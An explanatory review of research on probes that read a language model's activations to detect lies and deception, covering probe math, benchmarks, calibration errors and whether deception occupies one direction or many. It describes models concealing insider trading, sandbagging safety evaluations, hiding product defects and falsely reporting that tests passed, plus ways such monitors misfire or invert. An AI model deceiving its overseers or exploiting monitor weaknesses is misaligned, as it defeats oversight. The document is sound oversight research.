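# Detecting falsehood and deception inside language models: one probe direction or many weak detectors

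## What an internal lie detector reads

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Companies train it on a large body of writing, then tune it to act as an assistant. The model sometimes makes false statements about matters on which it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. An internal lie detector is a second, much smaller program that tries to catch these cases by reading the numbers the model computes while producing the text, rather than the text itself.

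Internal lie detectors are appealing partly because a lie may leave no trace in the transcript, and partly because they need little compute. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that the simplest detector of this kind needs one small dot product per reply and no second run of the model.

### From text to a score

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 80 layers and uses a list of 8,192 numbers for each token.

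Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer makes two additions to the list. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then a small network, the MLP, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, write the update in a form that comes down to this:

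list after layer ℓ = list after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The running list is called the residual stream. Layers add to it without erasing it, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. Information added at layer 20 may still be readable at layer 50.

An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) in the residual stream at one layer for one token. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so a 50-token reply has 80 × 50 = 4,000 activations, and anyone building a detector has to decide which to read.

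Reading one takes a direction, which is a fixed vector of the same length as the activation. The score is their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Shrink everything to three numbers and it is easy to do by hand. Let the direction be (0.6, 0, 0.8), and let one token have the activation (2, 5, 1). Its score is

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0

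Another token, with the activation (−1, 5, 0.5), scores −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. With a cut-off at 1, the detector flags the first token but not the second. The middle number is the largest in both activations, but it doesn't affect the scores because the direction has a zero there, so this detector can't detect anything the model stores in that position.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. A single-direction probe works as in the example, at one layer. To score a whole reply, Al Zami and colleagues average the activations over its tokens and take the dot product with the probe's direction, which gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores.

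### False, knowingly false, deceptive

Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have the fact wrong. It may answer "Canberra" whenever someone asks plainly, but write "Sydney" here because its instructions push it to. Or it may write "Sydney" so that the user will believe it and act on it. Only the last case is what *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

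Accuracy is a poor measure of honesty in practice too. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60).

The hard part is establishing intent. Smith and colleagues borrow levels of deception from the study of animals. At a low level, a stick insect misleads birds without doing anything, while at a higher level, a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Much of what models do could belong at either level or somewhere between them. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably acting on reflex.

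For that reason, many researchers choose a less ambitious target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes while believing it false, whatever its intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trains probes on a large collection of such statements, counts a reply as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one thing that the model believes to be false, given everything that precedes the reply. A knowing falsehood can therefore be true. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia tells one if it answers "Canberra" to mislead.

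The definition also catches things that few people would call lies. EleutherAI, an open research group, complained about this in a 2026 post on a lie-detection competition it had entered. Its example was a reply that states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. That reply could not mislead anyone, yet the definition counts it as a lie, and it does the same with sarcasm. Including such cases seems acceptable because the definition avoids having to infer intentions, provided that nobody later treats a score on such data as evidence about scheming.

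### How researchers establish what a model believes

A lie detector requires labelled examples, and labelling a statement as a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept evidence of that belief from the context, from neutral questioning, or from training.

Context is the simplest source of labels. If a tool reports in the transcript that the tests failed and the model then tells the user they passed, the transcript alone is enough to label the claim. The label holds for any competent model, so researchers can build such a dataset once and use it on many models.

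Neutral questioning covers facts that are not in the transcript. Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" when the answers disagree. Their automated labels matched hand labels in 86% of 150 checked cases, which leaves a fair amount of noise. Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and lying replies from four open models, uses a similar method. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark's instructed-deception portion counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right.

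This assumes that the model holds the same belief under the loaded prompt as under the neutral one. Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to call itself Gemini again. Labeling both cases as "lying" would train the detector on examples of two different things.

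The remaining way to establish what a model believes is through its training. Researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately fine-tuned to have some fault, and assume that the model believes the fact it was trained on. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) notes that a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might just produce the words by reflex. The paper examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

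Cooney and colleagues required evidence that their own model organisms act on the beliefs they hide. One, trained to believe that the user is a woman, translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine *allée*, and in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) it gives the user's sex as the reason. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's sex. This is good evidence that the model holds the belief, but Cooney and colleagues admit that the approach is circular. Verifying a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test set contains only lies that some method can already expose.

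The importance of these labels is clearest when the replies are identical. In one part of Liars' Bench, the model is asked hazardous questions, and Al Zami and colleagues count 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The benchmark labels 78 of them as lies and 112 as honest. Since the wording is the same, only the question or the activations can distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

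### One sentence, three verdicts

Researchers train truth probes, lie detectors and deception detectors on different material, though the terms are often used interchangeably. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for each. Truth probes are trained on simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. Lie detectors are typically trained on statements a model makes when instructed to be honest or dishonest. Deception detectors may be trained on short stories in which a character stands to gain by misleading someone.

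Von Klinski and colleagues give the example of a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, a persona that the model adopts on instruction. When asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun, the persona says no. A truth probe should flag this answer because the model represents it as false. Whether a lie detector should flag it depends on whether the persona's belief or the default assistant's belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues choose the default assistant's, because a user who reads the claim is exposed to the same misinformation either way. A deception detector should probably not flag the answer if the user asked for the role-play. The table shows the results that a perfect detector of each kind would give.

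| What the model writes | Truth probe | Lie detector | Deception detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | passes | passes | passes |
| A user's false claim, quoted in order to correct it | flags | passes | passes |
| A false claim in a role the user asked for | flags | depends on whose belief counts | passes |
| "The tests passed", after seeing them fail, to win approval | flags | flags | flags |
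| A true statement meant to mislead | passes | passes | flags |

An internal detector has access only to what the model represents, so a model that is sincerely wrong looks sincere (top row).

Real probes are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because they pick up whatever accompanied falsehood in their training data. In one of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one is in square brackets, as instructed, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tried did worse than guessing on this test, apparently because the probes had learned something closer to disobedience than to falsehood.

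The serious gap is the bottom row, misleading but true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates it with a court case. Asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, a Mr Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but it hid the personal accounts he had also held. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest, a false and a misleading-but-true answer, and ran truth probes over them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading truths and 23% of the honest answers. After training on statements set in short dialogues, it flagged 84% of the lies, 74% of the misleading truths and 7% of the honest answers.

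The improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Some of Berger's misleading answers barely address the question. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the model says what African predators hunt. A probe trained on dialogues may therefore be detecting irrelevance. The models were also small.

Smith and colleagues argued that a detector of knowing falsehoods could in principle catch all strategic deception, since deceivers must be able to state falsehoods. Berger disputes this. As a partial fix, Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers. A direct question about his personal accounts would have forced Mr Bronston to confess, lie or refuse to answer. But someone has to think of the question, and EleutherAI expects that agents on long tasks will mislead through omission and slanted reporting, without any single claim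 being false.

### Ten replies, scored

Suppose a detector scores ten replies, and someone already knows which five are deceptive.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 9, 8, 6, 5, 2 |
| Honest replies | 7, 4, 3, 1, 0 |

The AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. Five deceptive and five honest replies make 25 pairs. The deceptive replies that scored 9 and 8 each outscore all five honest ones, those that scored 6 and 5 outscore four each, and the one that scored 2 outscores two. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

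To act on the scores, an operator needs a cut-off. If the detector flags every reply scoring above 7.5, it catches two of the five deceptive replies (40% recall) with no false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 4.5 doubles recall to 80%, but also flags one honest reply in five (a 20% false-positive rate). The AUROC is 0.80 in both cases because it measures how the scores rank the replies, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

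Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. If users start asking for longer answers and every score rises by 3, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.80. But the cut-off of 7.5, which the operator chose because it gave no false alarms, now flags one honest reply in five. Inversion, where the AUROC is clearly below 0.5, is worse. If the new data reversed the order of the ten scores, the AUROC would be 0.20, and honest replies would mostly score as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the detector's sign would correct the ranking on the new data but invert it on the data where the detector used to work.

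Both problems appear on the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's standard probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these questions. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks the replies well but catches none of the lies at the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

### One direction or many

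One design tries to address these failures with a better direction, using a single-direction probe that is well fitted and well placed. The other is an ensemble, which combines the scores of weak detectors that cover different layers, tokens and kinds of lie. Each weak detector is better than chance but too inaccurate to use alone. A wide probe is similar to an ensemble, but it is a single probe trained jointly on activations from many layers, many tokens or both.

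Whether one probe is enough or many detectors are needed depends on how models represent honesty, which is not settled. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this is the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which it is the best description of only some. If honesty has a single direction that stays the same across situations, one good probe is enough and further detectors add little. If honesty is spread over several directions, or if a denial of knowledge and a false progress report are represented differently, one probe will miss some deception.

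Finding one direction that works does not show that it captures every kind of deception. Barez and colleagues note that researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures may carry refusal too. Smith and colleagues question whether different kinds of deception must share a signal at all. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without any internal marker for it, because the search finds each move separately. By default, they expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms. If so, an ensemble of detectors would help only with the kinds that somebody had thought to include.

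After the competition, EleutherAI re-tested probes and found that each did very well on some datasets but worse than chance on at least one other. This led it to favor many detectors over one. It proposes running a set of narrow probes next time, for instance to detect whether a reply is terse or whether the model changed its mind midway, but the post gives no results for this approach.

Two properties of activations, superposition and redundancy, affect whether combining many weak detectors would help. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it causes interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active at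 the time. Combining several readings that are affected by different features might cancel some of this interference. Redundancy is the presence of the same information in several places. Detectors that read those places make the same errors, so ten of them are little better than one. Redundancy is likely in the residual stream because later layers inherit what earlier ones wrote.

Differences in performance between probes may also come partly from their training data rather than their design. Von Klinski and colleagues compared probes that were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, though also in which tokens they read. On one role-play test with Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.90. A new single-direction probe, whose training examples included true answers that broke the instructions and false ones that followed them, reached 0.98.

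## How to fit a single direction and what it achieves

Single-direction probes for deception grew out of probes for truth. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to find a truth direction without labels, by looking for one that places a statement and its opposite far apart. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained classifiers on statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) noted in *The Geometry of Truth* that both kinds of probe generalized badly, and that Azaria and Mitchell's failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, unambiguous statements and found directions in Llama 2 models that separated true statements from false ones across topics, more consistently in the larger models.

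Since then, researchers have moved from detecting falsehood in statements a model reads to detecting the intention to deceive in replies it generates. They still use Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but now to build deception probes.

### Collecting contrasting examples

A probe can pick up any difference between its deceptive and honest examples, so builders try to keep everything except the deception the same. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of training examples that differ only in their instructions. Each pair presents the same true fact as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.

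The part of the reply used for training stops before the fact is complete. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The blue whale is the", which could still lead to "largest" or "smallest". If the whole sentence were included, every example labelled deceptive would contain a complete true statement. Because the reply is cut short, the honest and deceptive examples share the same reply text, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. Researchers hope this difference reflects an intention to deceive.

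Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with 306 true facts, cutting the last five words of each. In one of their examples, about Pluto, this leaves the probe with 7 of 56 tokens. They exclude the instruction from the probe's input because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would give away the label.

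Researchers write both of the model's replies in this training set, so the model itself never lies. A probe could do well by learning whether the model has been told to misbehave. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a training set of simple role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio describe a role-play collection from the same team with 371 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive answer to the same question. The two answers are worded differently, so the probe can learn from the reply's content as well as from the model's state.

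### Choosing the layer and the tokens

To fit a direction, researchers run the model once over each example and store the residual stream at the permitted tokens. Bajwa and Poesio, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then rescale each entry in the vector to mean zero and standard deviation one. The result is still a single direction. Dividing an entry by its standard deviation *s* and multiplying by a weight *w* is the same as multiplying by *w*/*s*, so the score remains one dot product plus a constant.

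A layer near the middle of the model is usually a good place to probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried ten depths in three models. A layer about 44% of the way through came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one, averaged over three concepts, none of which was deception. The choice looks less safe for lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared layers 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The AUROC of a logistic-regression probe rose from 0.76 at the earlier layer to 0.84 at the later one on lies about whether the model was a human or an AI, but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects.

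Held-out training examples can be a poor guide to which layer the probe should use. When von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer that best separated such examples, the paired-instruction probe on Llama 3.3 70B ended up at layer 4 of 80, presumably because the two instructions are so easy to tell apart that even the first few layers do it perfectly. They instead chose the layer by its results on a separate set of role-plays, which gave layer 22. Choosing the layer therefore requires a second, less artificial set of examples, which can then no longer serve as a clean test.

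A reply has many tokens, and the detector has to turn their scores into one. The simplest option is to read only the last token, where attention can have gathered information from all the earlier ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average over the reply. Averaging lets a reviewer see which words raised the score, but it dilutes short lies. If ten tokens of a 100-token reply score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5, while the ten tokens alone would average 5. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated classes better than the maximum did in all three of their models, though only for truthfulness and sentiment.

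Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. In the version Bajwa and Poesio describe, a trained vector *q* gives token *t* the weight

*a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *h*ₛ)

where *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t* and the sum runs over all the permitted tokens. The weights add up to 1. The detector then scores the weighted average of the activations along a direction *w*. Strictly speaking this makes two directions, one for choosing tokens and one for scoring them.

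The choice of layer and tokens may matter less than the wording of the paired instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying several choices at once. The layer accounted for 2.7% of the variation in performance and the choice of tokens for 0.6%, while the wording of the instructions accounted for about 70%. But they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the result doesn't show that a very early layer would work.

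### Three formulas for the direction

Write μ₁ for the average activation over the deceptive examples and μ₀ for the average over the honest ones. The difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction, is

*w* = μ₁ − μ₀

The formula requires no training. It ignores noise, meaning the variation among examples with the same label, such as differences in topic, length or tone. No other direction would separate the classes better if the noise were equally large in every direction and had the same bell-shaped distribution in both classes, but real activations are far from meeting these conditions.

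Linear discriminant analysis corrects for uneven noise:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table that records how much each position in the vector varies among examples of the same class and which positions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives noisy positions less weight. This method assumes that the noise in both classes follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. Sadeghi and Becker point out that under this assumption no other score of any kind has a higher AUROC.

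An example with two numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose both numbers are on average one unit higher for deceptive replies than for honest ones. Within each class, the numbers are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The difference of means is (1, 1). Discriminant analysis divides each difference by its variance, 0.25 or 4, which gives (4, 0.25). With normal noise, the AUROC is 0.75 for the difference of means and 0.93 for the discriminant analysis direction.

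The correction works well only when the training data resembles the data in use. If the noise moves to the first number, the corrected direction drops to 0.65, while the plain difference stays at 0.75. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when they test on the same kind of data they trained on, and use the plain difference otherwise.

Logistic regression takes another route. It models the probability that an example is deceptive as

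*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

and searches for the direction *w* and constant *b* that minimize

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the training examples, with *y* = 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, and the last term penalizes large weights. This method assumes only that the log-odds of deception rise linearly along one direction, and doesn't require the noise to have a particular shape. When the assumptions of discriminant analysis hold, both methods give the same direction with enough data.

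There is never enough data. For Llama 3.3 70B, with 8,192 numbers per activation, the covariance table has about 33.6 million separate entries. A few thousand examples cannot pin them down, and the table then has no inverse. The usual repair is to add a constant to its diagonal:

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where *I* is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps the covariance and brings back the difference of means, while a small one trusts the estimated noise almost completely. Sadeghi and Becker use this formula as a sliding scale between the two methods.

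Logistic regression also has trouble when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because some direction will nearly always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. With almost no regularization penalty, the fit converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Marks and Tegmark show that this can tilt the probe away from the true feature whenever another feature overlaps with it, which superposition makes likely. The strength of the penalty, λ, therefore matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set it to 10, according to Bajwa and Poesio, and Natarajan and colleagues found that 1 worked best for their probes.

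The direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes it. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it writes. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception but the reverse for sycophancy, where the model defers to a user's mistaken belief. For a monitor that only reads activations, logistic regression with a strong penalty seems the sensible default. The difference of means is a good check on it, since a large gap between the two suggests that the fit depends heavily on noise in the training set.

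### Setting the cut-off

The builder sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm by running the probe over ordinary conversations that should contain no deception and finding the score that only 1% of them exceed. Many researchers use Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with replies from the model they are monitoring. This method needs no examples of lies, but it fixes the false-positive rate only for Alpaca. Honest replies on more sensitive subjects may trigger the alarm far more often.

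The details of this step can change the main result. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and could match its published performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile over all tokens in the calibration set, but the method as described first averages over each reply and then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. Correcting the error lowered recall on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

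It is a little surprising that the corrected cut-off is higher and catches less, since averages vary less than single tokens. Very short replies may be the reason. A three-token reply with a high score has little effect when all tokens are pooled, but it counts as much as any other reply when scores are averaged per reply. The AUROC would not have revealed the problem because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

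### What the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on replies the model itself had produced in much more realistic situations. In one, the model works as a trader and conceals that it acted on inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC for telling deceptive from honest replies ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. It caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies when the cut-off was set for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, though the later correction puts this figure in doubt.

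A probe fitted to a few hundred unfinished factual statements, on topics such as whales and planets, transferred remarkably well. This is the best single piece of evidence that a general direction for deceptive intent exists and that a simple fit can find it. The team still judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, reports that the probe scored Alpaca replies much lower than replies from the test scenarios. This suggested to the team that the probe was partly detecting text related to deception rather than deception itself. If so, an honest trader who discusses insider trading would score higher than a chatbot giving out a recipe. This makes recall at 1% false positives look better than it should, because the false positive rate is measured on the Alpaca replies. The AUROC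 doesn't have this problem where it compares honest and deceptive replies to the same scenario.

The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. In some failures, the individual token scores looked reasonable, but their average put the reply on the wrong side of the threshold. Other failures had no obvious explanation, including one in which the probe fired on a plainly honest reply.

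The team tried several variants:

| Training or reading method | Result according to Apollo Research |
|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | Separates honest from deceptive replies well, but not deceptive replies from unrelated chat |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts | Somewhat worse throughout |
| Reading the activations after adding "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" | Nearly perfect at separating deceptive replies from unrelated chat |
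| One question about deception, answered "yes" and "no", with no other examples | Poor |

The last of these recipes is the simplest possible, since it only subtracts one activation from another. Von Klinski and colleagues explain that the resulting direction worked only with its sign reversed, which is a reason to doubt any probe.

Apollo Research gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it whether Llama had been deceptive. The best probes performed about as well as this text-only baseline, even though the team had spent more effort on the probes. So a careful reader could spot most of the deception in the test scenarios, but an internal detector would be most needed where the text doesn't reveal the deception.

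The recipe carries over to newer models. Cooney and colleagues fitted it separately to 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and tested it on lies the models were prompted to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. The median was 0.84, with results from 0.64 to 0.95, and accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models. The recipe did far worse on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning.

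### The case that one direction is enough

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether a more elaborate detector would find something that a single direction misses. They studied hallucination, the production of false or unsupported text, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets. They gave the models matching pairs of factual and hallucinated texts, took the activation at the last token and fitted a range of classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

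| Detector at one layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Discriminant analysis with a stabilized covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

Every row except the last uses a single direction. The neural network can fit a curved boundary, but it scored within 0.002 of penalized logistic regression in all nine cases, so the curve apparently didn't help. Strengthening the penalty mattered much more, raising the average AUROC on instruction-tuned versions of the models from 0.935 to 0.957, a larger gain than any added complexity brought.

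Lee and colleagues also built twelve more complicated detectors, including some that track how activations change from layer to layer and some that first convert activations into scores for words. None beat penalized logistic regression. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth, a method for transfer between datasets, has no comparable score. This is weaker evidence for logistic regression than it seems, because the team designed the twelve to test particular ideas about geometry, and someone else might have built stronger rivals.

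The claim in the paper's title rests on another result. When the team removed the difference of means from the activations, a linear probe fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. This was bound to happen, because once both classes have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every position a weight of zero, however else the classes differ. The score of 0.834 for the difference of means alone is more informative. That direction recovers about three quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing, and correcting for noise recovers most of the rest. One direction is enough here, but it is tilted away from the difference of means, and finding the tilt takes a few hundred examples. With 200 or fewer, a method restricted to three directions did better than logistic regression on the full activation.

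It is unclear how much of this applies to lying. Moustafa and colleagues criticize older honesty benchmarks for confusing lying with hallucination. The models in this study were reading text that someone else had prepared, not hallucinating, so the probe measured something closer to whether a model recognizes a false or unsupported passage. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5 7B, Lee and colleagues applied the difference of means from such pairs to answers the model had written itself and got an AUROC of 0.477.

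The directions also differed between the datasets. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.12. Directions from two halves of one dataset, split by subject, had a similarity of 0.85. The study's statistical lesson carries over to lie detection: with thousands of dimensions and limited examples, a well-penalized linear probe is hard to outperform. But the study does not support the idea that a single direction covers every kind of falsehood, let alone every kind of lie.

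*Caught and Corrected*, Glover's 2026 account of work at the company CapSen AI, provides evidence about deception itself. Nobody told the models to lie. In each of 48 scenarios, a model discovered something inconvenient, such as that a battery it was selling loses 40% of its capacity in six months, and then someone asked about it. The models often hid the truth. Another model graded about 6,900 replies against the facts, and the direction was the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest replies at one middle layer.

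Its AUROC was 0.84 on Gemma 3 4B, 0.97 on the 12B version, 0.92 on the 27B version and 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B. Glover compared each deceptive reply only with honest replies from the same scenario, and tested on scenarios left out of the fit. A probe that reacted only to the subject of deception would gain nothing from this comparison, which answers the main worry about the earlier probe. Reply length alone gave an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68. The last token of the prompt, read before the model had answered, gave 0.45 to 0.59, so the signal appears when the model answers. Logistic regression and a small neural network trained on the same activations did no better than the subtraction.

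The same direction also changed what the models did. Glover added it to the activations, with the sign chosen to favour honesty, while the prompt ordered the model to keep the problem hidden. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. Asking for honesty in the prompt produced at most 11% honest replies. A direction that only accompanied deception would be unlikely to have this effect. Adding too much of the direction, however, made the replies incoherent.

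However, the direction has a narrower meaning than "deception". It was almost identical to one that Glover built from grades for concealment alone (cosine similarity of at least 0.98), and it tended to miss outright falsehoods that involved little concealment. The scenarios came from only three families, all about unwelcome facts, so they did not cover cases such as invented citations, where the model has no unwelcome fact to hide.

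One direction seems to be enough to detect a kind of deception that the probe's builder already has examples of. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. Nine of the ten probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. But these results come from ten different directions, each tested on the same kind of deception it was fitted to.

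## How to test whether one direction holds the signal

Probes that each work on their own deception dataset could be imperfect estimates of a single direction, or they could measure several separate things. High accuracy on each dataset is consistent with both explanations.

Researchers have three main ways to test whether the signal lies in one direction or many. They can project out the direction a probe has found and see whether a new probe still works, erase everything a linear probe can learn from, or restrict the probe to a few dimensions. The number each test produces is easy to over-interpret.

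### Projecting a direction out and fitting again

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove gender information from word vectors. For deception, the steps are:

1. Fit a linear probe and scale its direction *w* to length 1.
2. Remove each activation's component along *w*: *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*.
3. Fit a new probe to the results.
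4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing, and count the rounds.

After step 2, every activation scores zero along *w*, so the new probe can only use the information that remains. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, but the number of directions does not necessarily equal the number of separate places where the model stores the label.

One round in two dimensions shows the problem with that reading. Suppose honest replies have an average activation of (0, 0) and deceptive ones (3, 1). Within each class the two numbers vary independently, with normal noise and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. Discriminant analysis divides each difference by its variance, 2.25 or 1, and gives the direction (0.8, 0.6) after scaling. Its AUROC is 0.94. The deceptive average scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 along it, so projecting the direction out moves that average to

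(3, 1) − 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8)

The honest average stays at (0, 0). The two averages are still one unit apart, and a new probe along (0.6, −0.8) has an AUROC of 0.72. After another projection, nothing is left, so INLP counts two directions.

Yet with noise like this, no detector of any kind beats the original direction. The old probe's score already contains all the information about the label that the new probe's score does, so combining the two would not improve detection, and INLP's count of two directions is one more than needed.

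The count also depends on how the builder fits the probe. If the builder instead projects out the difference of means, (3, 1), the two class averages become equal, the next linear probe scores 0.5, and the count for the same data is one.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same thing in real word vectors. INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to hide gender from linear classifiers, while a single projection along the difference of means was enough. They had fitted INLP's directions with a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the classes. Its direction depends mainly on the examples near the boundary, so one projection can leave the class averages well apart. When they added random projections after their single one, the effects on the rest of the word vectors matched those of INLP's many rounds.

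*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to deception. Four Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and two DeepSeek reasoning models (1.5 and 7 billion) wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a large exam for language models, and covered subjects such as philosophy, marketing and nutrition. A logistic-regression probe on the last token did little better than chance on the smallest models, but its accuracy was about 0.8 on the 7B and 14B Qwen models and above 0.9 on the larger DeepSeek model.

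Accuracy fell to chance after between about 20 rounds, for Qwen 3B, and nearly 100, for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. Boxo and colleagues conclude that the models have many directions related to deception, and suspect that more capable models will have more.

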